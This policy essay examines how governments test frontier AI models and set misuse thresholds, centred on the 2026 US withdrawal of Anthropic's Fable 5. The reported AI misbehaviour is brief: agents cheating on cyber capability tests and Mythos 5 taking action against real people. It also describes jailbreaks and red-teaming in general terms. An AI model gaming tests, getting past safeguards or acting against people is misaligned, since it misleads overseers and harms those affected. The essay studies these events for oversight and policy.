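In October 2026 the institute also published a study of openly released protein models whose training data had been filtered, much as Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Filtering worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but further training could sometimes undo it. Results from protein models don't establish how well Moonshot's filtering will last in a chatbot, but they support the suspicion that publishing a model's weights weakens this kind of safeguard.

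### The cost of a good test

Government testers can underestimate a model just as developers can. Before the December report, the institute spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model. The same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks then rose by almost ten percentage points, and the new setup needed only about 13% as much computation as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. Those improvements took about as long as METR's entire period of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which was two working weeks.

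The institute followed this in July 2026 with a study of testing budgets. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and testers normally limit how much computation it can use. The institute found that raising the limit changed agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier AI appeared to be advancing. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones could distort decisions about release.

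For example, suppose an agent succeeds at a break-in once in every 50 attempts. A tester who pays for one attempt will probably record a failure, while an attacker who pays for 100 has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once. A finding that a model can't do something therefore depends on the testing budget as well as the model. The right budget depends on the threat model, since a state can pay for far more attempts than a lone criminal. Repeated attempts also matter more in cybersecurity than in biology, where each failed laboratory attempt may take days of work.

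Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown that it could attack a real target, and someone has to read its work closely to catch the shortcut.

The AI Security Institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident in which Mythos 5 took action against real people and organisations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. Companies kept releasing models during the pause, including Claude Opus 5.5. A country with one main testing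 body can lose much of its ability to study a subject when that body has to stop work.

### Expertise without a threshold

On 12 October 2026 the institute published guidance for developers. Daws (2026) writes in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that it addresses gaps that appear while companies train and test frontier models. The institute thought that rapid progress had outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that dangers were now emerging earlier, during development. A rule that applies only at release would not cover those dangers.

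The AI Security Institute offered this as expert advice. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", though the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards. Its results influence policy in a similar way. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, they feed into the government's dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

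Britain still has no misuse threshold of its own. The institute measures models against the companies' thresholds, among other things, and could probably tell whether a model had crossed most of the thresholds ministers might set. The parliamentary committee's list of ten gaps in British policy begins with the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks. The committee argued that government, which is accountable to Parliament, should define them.

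### CAISI

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

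CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If good tests are as expensive as the British institute found, this budget limits how many models CAISI can test thoroughly, although agencies that work with it may supply some of the staff and equipment.

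CAISI's access is better than its budget would suggest. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials can test these companies' models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Access to these versions removes one of the main advantages developers have over outsiders.

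The agreements also allow experts from several agencies to test models in classified environments, where a biologist could compare a model's answers with secret information about a foreign weapons programme. However, NIST describes the official task of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as leading the unclassified evaluations, so CAISI would depend on other agencies for classified testing.

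CAISI's published assessments have mostly concerned Chinese models. It has evaluated several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro in April 2026, as well as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. All of these are open-weight models or come from companies that publish weights, so testers don't need the developer's permission. Such assessments are useful because no American threshold can keep an openly published Chinese model away from attackers. But outsiders can learn little from them about whether CAISI agrees with American companies' decisions.

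### CAISI's independence

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has been acting director.

In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, also told the AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISI.

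Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI was never independent as a court is, because the commerce secretary answers to the president. Its official duties also conflict, because it serves as industry's main contact in government and has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, while testing those technologies for danger. An informal connection to the White House adds to this problem because outsiders can't easily tell what officials there have asked for.

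NIST's early December list of CAISI's work is hard to reconcile with the claim that CAISI had stopped publishing. The newest entry is a draft guide to evaluating uplift, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Earlier entries cover recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August.

Separating guidance from test results makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. CAISI is now publishing advice on how to test, and it has continued to cover Chinese models. The list includes no American models among its evaluations from 2025 and 2026. The last test of an American model on the list appears to be a joint one with Britain, from when both countries' bodies were called AI Safety Institutes. Either CAISI resumed publishing after a gap, or the Associated Press was describing a narrower halt in publication. Either way,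 most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations remain unpublished.

The draft on uplift could still be important because developers measure uplift against different baselines, and a shared method would make it easier to see which company was accepting more risk. The method would remain voluntary, and somebody would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

### Executive Order 14409

For cyberattacks, the United States has gone beyond testing models against companies' thresholds and has set one of its own. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out a process with several steps:

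1. Three departments, the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities and determine the threshold. The War Department acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed, after consulting officials from the White House and other agencies. A model that has passed is a "covered frontier model".
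3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The government gets its 30 days before partners get early access, so the public release may come even later. Those 30 days leave time for a two-week effort like the one that improved the British institute's results, if the NSA has people ready to start when the model arrives. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

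Developers can decline to take part, but they can't stop the NSA from building the benchmark, because this part of the order has no opt-out (Breaking Defense, 2026). In principle the NSA could run the benchmark on any model it can get hold of, including one already on sale. But if it tested a model only after release, it would learn of any danger too late to help anyone prepare.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other weaknesses. Major developers might refuse to join, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The order provides no new money. Gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats on federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

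The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but didn't release it. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that this had not changed by 10 September. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's list of open questions included which models it covered.

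There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Attackers could learn from them which weaknesses the NSA cares about, and developers could train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. These reasons apply less strongly to the threshold itself. OpenAI publishes the wording of its "Critical" cyber threshold without publishing its tests, and the NSA could do something similar. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the American benchmark with the European Union's public criteria for classifying models. The firm also expects the benchmark to change as the technology does. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if the threshold changed.

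The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The order divides the standard-setting among three departments, but the NSA is central to both tasks. For example, the benchmark might test how well models find software flaws but not how well they trick employees into giving up passwords. A model that excelled at this kind of deception could then fall below the threshold, and the people reviewing the result would be the same ones who had left that skill out of the benchmark. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

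Frontier developers also set their own standards and judge their own models by them, so the objection applies to them too. But people can read and dispute Anthropic's thresholds and system cards, as Mowshowitz did over Mythos 5.2. The NSA, on the other hand, doesn't make money when it approves a model. Its likely biases are those of an intelligence agency, which may want a powerful hacking tool for its own use or see threats more readily than benefits.

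Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. It got approval for a general release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, calls this licensing in all but name. It argues that an export order against Anthropic's models two weeks earlier had shown other companies what might happen if they refused. The text of the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. GPT-5.6 also came out before the framework was finished, so its launch is evidence of what officials could obtain informally and may not show how the framework works.

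The order shows that a state can set a capability threshold without leaving the job to developers, but not that the threshold is a good one, which so far only a small group of people can check.

### The EU AI Office and other institutes

In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only some of them work on the safety of frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry. The total is therefore not comparable with the British institute's 100-plus technical staff.

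The AI Office can make up for some of this with its powers. It can demand access to a model or order a company to withdraw one, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can do. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models.

So far its work has relied heavily on what companies send it, as in its inquiries into the summer's hacking incidents. Reading documents critically takes some expertise, but it is different from running a test. An official may see that a company used a small testing budget, but finding out how much the model could do with a larger one requires paying for the computation and building the tools.

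The European Union also has a public threshold for which models get the most scrutiny. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold only determines which companies have extra duties. Those companies still define their own risk tiers, so Europe, like Britain, has no official definition of how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

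Other governments are starting to build capacity. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). An international network already connects bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) reported that the network had completed its first best-practice guidance by its July meeting in Seoul. Sharing methods could save smaller countries from inventing their own tests, but those countries would still need access to the models. The network also doesn't include China, which produces several of the strongest open-weight models.

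### Checking the cryptographic findings

Two events in late 2026 tested governments' ability to check a developer's discovery. Both concerned cryptography, a field in which governments had experts long before they had AI institutes.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its unreleased models had found the results. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A computer had checked the proofs, so the main uncertainty was what they meant for systems in use. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expected the attack to improve. NIST made its own assessment and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

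The second case involved more secrecy. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. US officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat to the public.

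Outsiders could examine the lattice papers themselves but had to rely on the agencies and the two companies for the December findings. The word of two governments' experts is still better evidence than a company's word alone. But the British check probably wasn't fully independent of the American one, because it started from an American briefing.

Checking a discovery is also easier than judging the model that made it. A mathematician can confirm that an attack works without knowing how the model found it or whether the model could find many more. In both cases the companies disclosed their results. If they hadn't, the agencies would have had to either test the models themselves, with enough computation to reproduce the discoveries, or find the weaknesses on their own.

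### The bodies compared

Each of these bodies can help set a threshold, but their strengths differ. CAISI has access to models but may lack the money to use that access fully, and the AI Office has more authority than testing experience.

| | What can the model do? | How much uplift does it give an attacker? | How well do the safeguards hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong. It has its own biology and cyber tests and had tested more than 30 models by 2025, but needs companies' consent for early access | Fairly strong. It has measured novices' uplift in writing protocols and works with defence and security agencies, but has published little on laboratory work | Strong. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system tested and can compare companies |
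| CAISI | Good access, including to models without safeguards, and more than 40 evaluations. Small budget and few public results on American models | Promising. It can draw on other agencies' classified knowledge, and its guide to measuring uplift is still a draft | Little public evidence |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Probably strong in cyber, but the benchmark and results are secret. The order gives it no role in biology | Well placed to know about cyberattackers. Whether the threshold takes this into account is not public | The order's benchmark measures ability and does not mention safeguards |
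| EU AI Office | Can demand results and access or appoint experts, but relies heavily on companies' reports so far | Can require companies to justify their estimates, but has no intelligence service of its own | Can demand evidence and order improvements, with little public record of its own testing |

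## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government made a frontier developer withdraw a model it had just released, which no American administration had done before. The order came from the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Neither the secretary nor CAISI has published the evidence for the order, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the case from Anthropic's statements, leaks and one hearing in Congress.

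### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company who said the government had approved the launch.

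Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak. Reports differ on how the news reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. The Financial Times, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy had raised only the broader worry. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

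The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for what followed. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China.

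On Friday 12 June, officials talked to Anthropic for hours and failed to persuade it to pull the model, one of them told Axios. Anthropic's side recalls being given 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take both models down over an unspecified threat to national security. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick seems to have expected this. When Dario Amodei told him that the model couldn't remain available under such a rule, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

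### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose the licence requirement by writing privately to a single company.

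Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had held in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world, and that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

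Neither power defines how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before the risk becomes unacceptable. Lutnick could choose that threshold himself and didn't have to state it.

### How it ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off. For four days, only the version with fewer safeguards was in use, which suggests that officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted classifiers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

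He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and grants no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

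Anthropic relaxed the tighter refusal threshold with Fable 5.1. Rival models had improved since June, and Anthropic's baseline depends on them, so the change doesn't prove that the June threshold was wrong.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

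Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak. Officials had presented their evidence only verbally, but Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, seems to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's findings and discussed them publicly. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to help at first, but the researchers got around the refusal, then had to do several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She thought the model had done what a defender would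 want. Anthropic chose who could see the document and gave it to her, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The two accounts may describe the same event. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it. Security teams use them to understand what to repair. An official who hears that a model wrote working attack code might call it a weapon, while an engineer who sees which flaw it exploited might not be worried. Anthropic's first statement didn't clear this up, because it mentioned only that Fable had found flaws. On 30 June the company disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one.

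### The four judgments

The argument in June mixed together all the judgments that go into a misuse threshold, and the public evidence on them is uneven.

| | Public evidence | Part played by government evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Anthropic's system card, which puts Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits | The UK AI Security Institute tested its cyber abilities |
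| How much uplift did the jailbreak give? | Anthropic's comparison with other models, and Moussouris's account of Amazon's report | No published comparison |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Red-teaming before launch, then Amazon's finding | The US government and the UK institute took part before launch. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Statements from both sides, with no limit given | None known. Lutnick decided |

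Nobody disputed the first judgment. Anthropic itself called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks, and had kept it from the public for that reason. Some observers thought the company had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collects this and other early reactions.

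The public evidence on uplift favors Anthropic. Anthropic reran the examples from Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Since Kimi is Chinese, an American export order couldn't have kept that ability from Chinese intelligence. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Dozens of practitioners took a similar view in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

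But flaws that every model can find are a poor test of what the best one could do with harder material. Officials could accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry that the same jailbreak would work on problems that only Mythos can solve. Mowshowitz, who thought the order absurd, proposed testing this on real software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the software using Fable and Amazon's technique, while others used the weaker models, to see whether the first group did better. No group would know where to look. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test of this kind.

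Before launch, testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. ITPro reported that an outside bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged that the British institute had made progress. Amazon's finding was consistent with these results. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would be found.

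According to Anthropic, the company under test, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". No one else has reported this verdict. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as a threat to national security. The order also barred the British institute's foreign staff from the model without a licence. Mowshowitz quotes reports that Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies and that Washington refused.

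The safeguards on GPT-5.5 had done worse. British testers found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Commerce Department put no export controls on GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios this was because other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That is a respectable reason, since the same safeguard weakness matters more in a more dangerous model. It also amounts to a capability threshold, which officials announced anonymously after they had enforced it.

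### How much risk to accept

Tests could not settle the remaining question of whether a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model. Herrera and Nolan reported that, according to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could provide them, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry. The Decoder made the same technical point, but noted that Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" once models knew enough science.

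According to Axios' *Scoop*, another official said the models had to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. On this view, even a small risk was worth avoiding because the risk was temporary and the delay was short.

Both sides could have read Amazon's report correctly and still disagreed. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending Fable for a few weeks would cost its users $1 billion, and that an attack using the full abilities of Mythos would do $100 billion of damage. Suspension is worthwhile if it prevents more than a 1% chance of such an attack. An official who put the chance at 2% would pull the model, and a company that put it at 0.1% would leave it up. The chance depends on how likely someone was to widen the jailbreak before Anthropic could fix it, and a report on one narrow technique provides little evidence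 about that. The calculation also leaves out the defenders who lost access to Mythos at the same time, which might have made an attack more likely.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading such findings, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4. Graders score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the first score is zero, graders stop and classify the finding as informational.

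The Amazon jailbreak would get that zero by Anthropic's own tests. The stopping rule therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because it ignores the possibility that a harmless result reveals a weakness someone could exploit for something more serious. Anthropic lets graders raise a final rating, but not lower it, when they think the formula underestimates the danger, which would give a worried official a recognised way to argue for a higher rating.

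### GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on a restricted basis on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It had planned an open launch, but officials asked for a limited preview after the company showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. The officials also knew which partners would get the model. Sam Altman wrote "Bad news" on X. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

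Differences between the two cases make it hard to draw conclusions from comparing them. At the government's request, OpenAI held its model back before release, so no customers lost a product they were already using. No one had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also agreed to what officials asked, two weeks after Anthropic had declined and lost both its models.

Officials did not say publicly in either case what a model had to achieve, or fail to achieve, before it could be released to the public. OpenAI called its preview a short-term step while the government worked out a "repeatable process" under Executive Order 14409. Altman accepted the testing but objected to how officials controlled access. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

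### Was the state right, uninformed or settling a score?

The most favourable reading is that the state corrected a misuse threshold that Anthropic had set badly. Anthropic had released a version of the most capable cyber model in existence, a well-informed partner had got past its safeguards within days, and the company's first response was to argue. It then built a better classifier and promised closer cooperation, which it might not have done so quickly without the order. An investor with at least $13 billion in Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the problem. This reading is weaker because the benefit of the correction is unclear. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier blocks routine defensive work, and no official has publicly identified a dangerous ability that it took away from attackers.

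Alternatively, the state may have acted on evidence it had not properly assessed. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first calls and the 90-minute demand, and a chief executive and a treasury secretary, neither of them a security engineer, relayed the news. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

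The government had the competence to check, since it could have called on CAISI and the NSA. Comparing Amazon's examples with what GPT-5.5 could do did not take long either, since Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of the order. It is unclear whether anyone asked the government's experts to make this comparison before Lutnick signed the letter, or whether he would have listened to them.

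A third interpretation is that the technical argument was cover for a political quarrel. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon then called the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. Sacks had called the company "woke". Rozenshtein reports that after the export order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated having kicked Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". Dean Ball, who had served in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed similar uncertainty about the motive and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

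The government's restriction of GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against this reading, because Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days before OpenAI's limited launch. The controls on Anthropic also lasted only 18 days, a short time if the motive was a grudge. Hegseth's pleasure is weak evidence about Lutnick's reasons. But officials can have a real fear and a grudge at the same time, and a grudge could have made them quicker to believe in the threat and less patient with Anthropic's explanation.

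The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that secret criteria would let a president use safety reviews for political ends. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But under secret criteria, it argues, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's, hold back a company while approving its competitor, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical. The pressure on companies is less hypothetical, because Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

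*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the wider pattern as securitisation, in which officials treat an issue as an urgent threat and so leave decisions about it to a small group, with less debate and disclosure. As with the NSA's benchmark, keeping the tests and techniques secret is easier to defend than keeping the criteria secret.

### What disclosure would settle

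Commerce could end much of the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggested within days of the order. More specific records would help to decide between the three readings:

- Amazon's report, with the technique removed. Independent experts could then check Moussouris's account and Anthropic's comparison.
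- CAISI's assessments, with their dates. An evaluation from before the evening of 12 June that found serious uplift would support the first reading. If CAISI tested the jailbreak only afterwards, or had already told Lutnick that the safeguards were strong, the first reading would be hard to defend.
- The results of an experiment like Mowshowitz's, run by a government tester. This would show whether the danger was real, whatever officials knew at the time.
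- The level of ability that officials had in mind when they said other models fell below Mythos, and the test results that placed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 above or below it.

The last of these matters most for the political charge. Officials might have skipped the technical check because they were uninformed or because they were vindictive, but uninformed officials would presumably have been just as alarmed by a similar report about OpenAI or Google. Records of how officials handled such reports, and of what they wrote to each other about Anthropic between 11 and 12 June, would be the best evidence of whether they held Anthropic to a different standard.

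## Whether knowing more gives anyone the right to decide

Suppose those records came out and showed that Anthropic had judged the Amazon jailbreak correctly and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had not. People would then have good reason to believe Anthropic, but that wouldn't give Anthropic the right to keep Fable 5 on sale after the government told it to stop. Philosophers distinguish epistemic authority, which gives others reason to believe what a person says, from practical authority, which is a right to make decisions that bind others. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, treat practical authority as concerning action rather than belief.

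The argument for leaving thresholds to developers starts from the premise that they know their models best and concludes that they should make a decision that affects everyone. Even if developers did know best on every judgment that goes into a threshold, outsiders would still need a way to tell when to believe them, and developers would still need to explain why being right should entitle them to decide.

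### Whether to believe a company with money at stake

Most citizens and legislators will never be able to evaluate a capability test themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought people in this position can sometimes still make justified choices about whom to trust, using five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests, and track records. He had in mind a novice listening to two experts who disagree, which was roughly the public's position in June.

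A novice usually can't check an expert's argument step by step, because much of it rests on claims that only specialists can assess. But if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice has some evidence of who knows more. By this standard Anthropic did better than the government in June, because it published comparisons with other models that no official has publicly rebutted. Officials may have had secrets to protect, though, and a debater who can't show the evidence will look weak even when right. Goldman also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are, and a developer with the money to produce a long, polished system card may have the same advantage.

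Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. Learning that a thousand of them agree with the guru adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, under which evidence should change someone's confidence according to how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if it is false. When two experts, X and Y, both assert a claim H, that ratio is:

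[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H) / P(Y asserts H | X does, not H)]

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand bracket equals one, and Y's agreement adds no further evidence.

Suppose a developer would report that its model is below a threshold 90% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Someone who was 50% confident that the model is below the threshold should become 75% confident after seeing the report. If a government laboratory then runs its own tests with the same accuracy and agrees, confidence should rise to 90%. If instead a consultant reads the developer's summary, and would endorse it 80% of the time whether or not it was true, confidence should stay at 75%.

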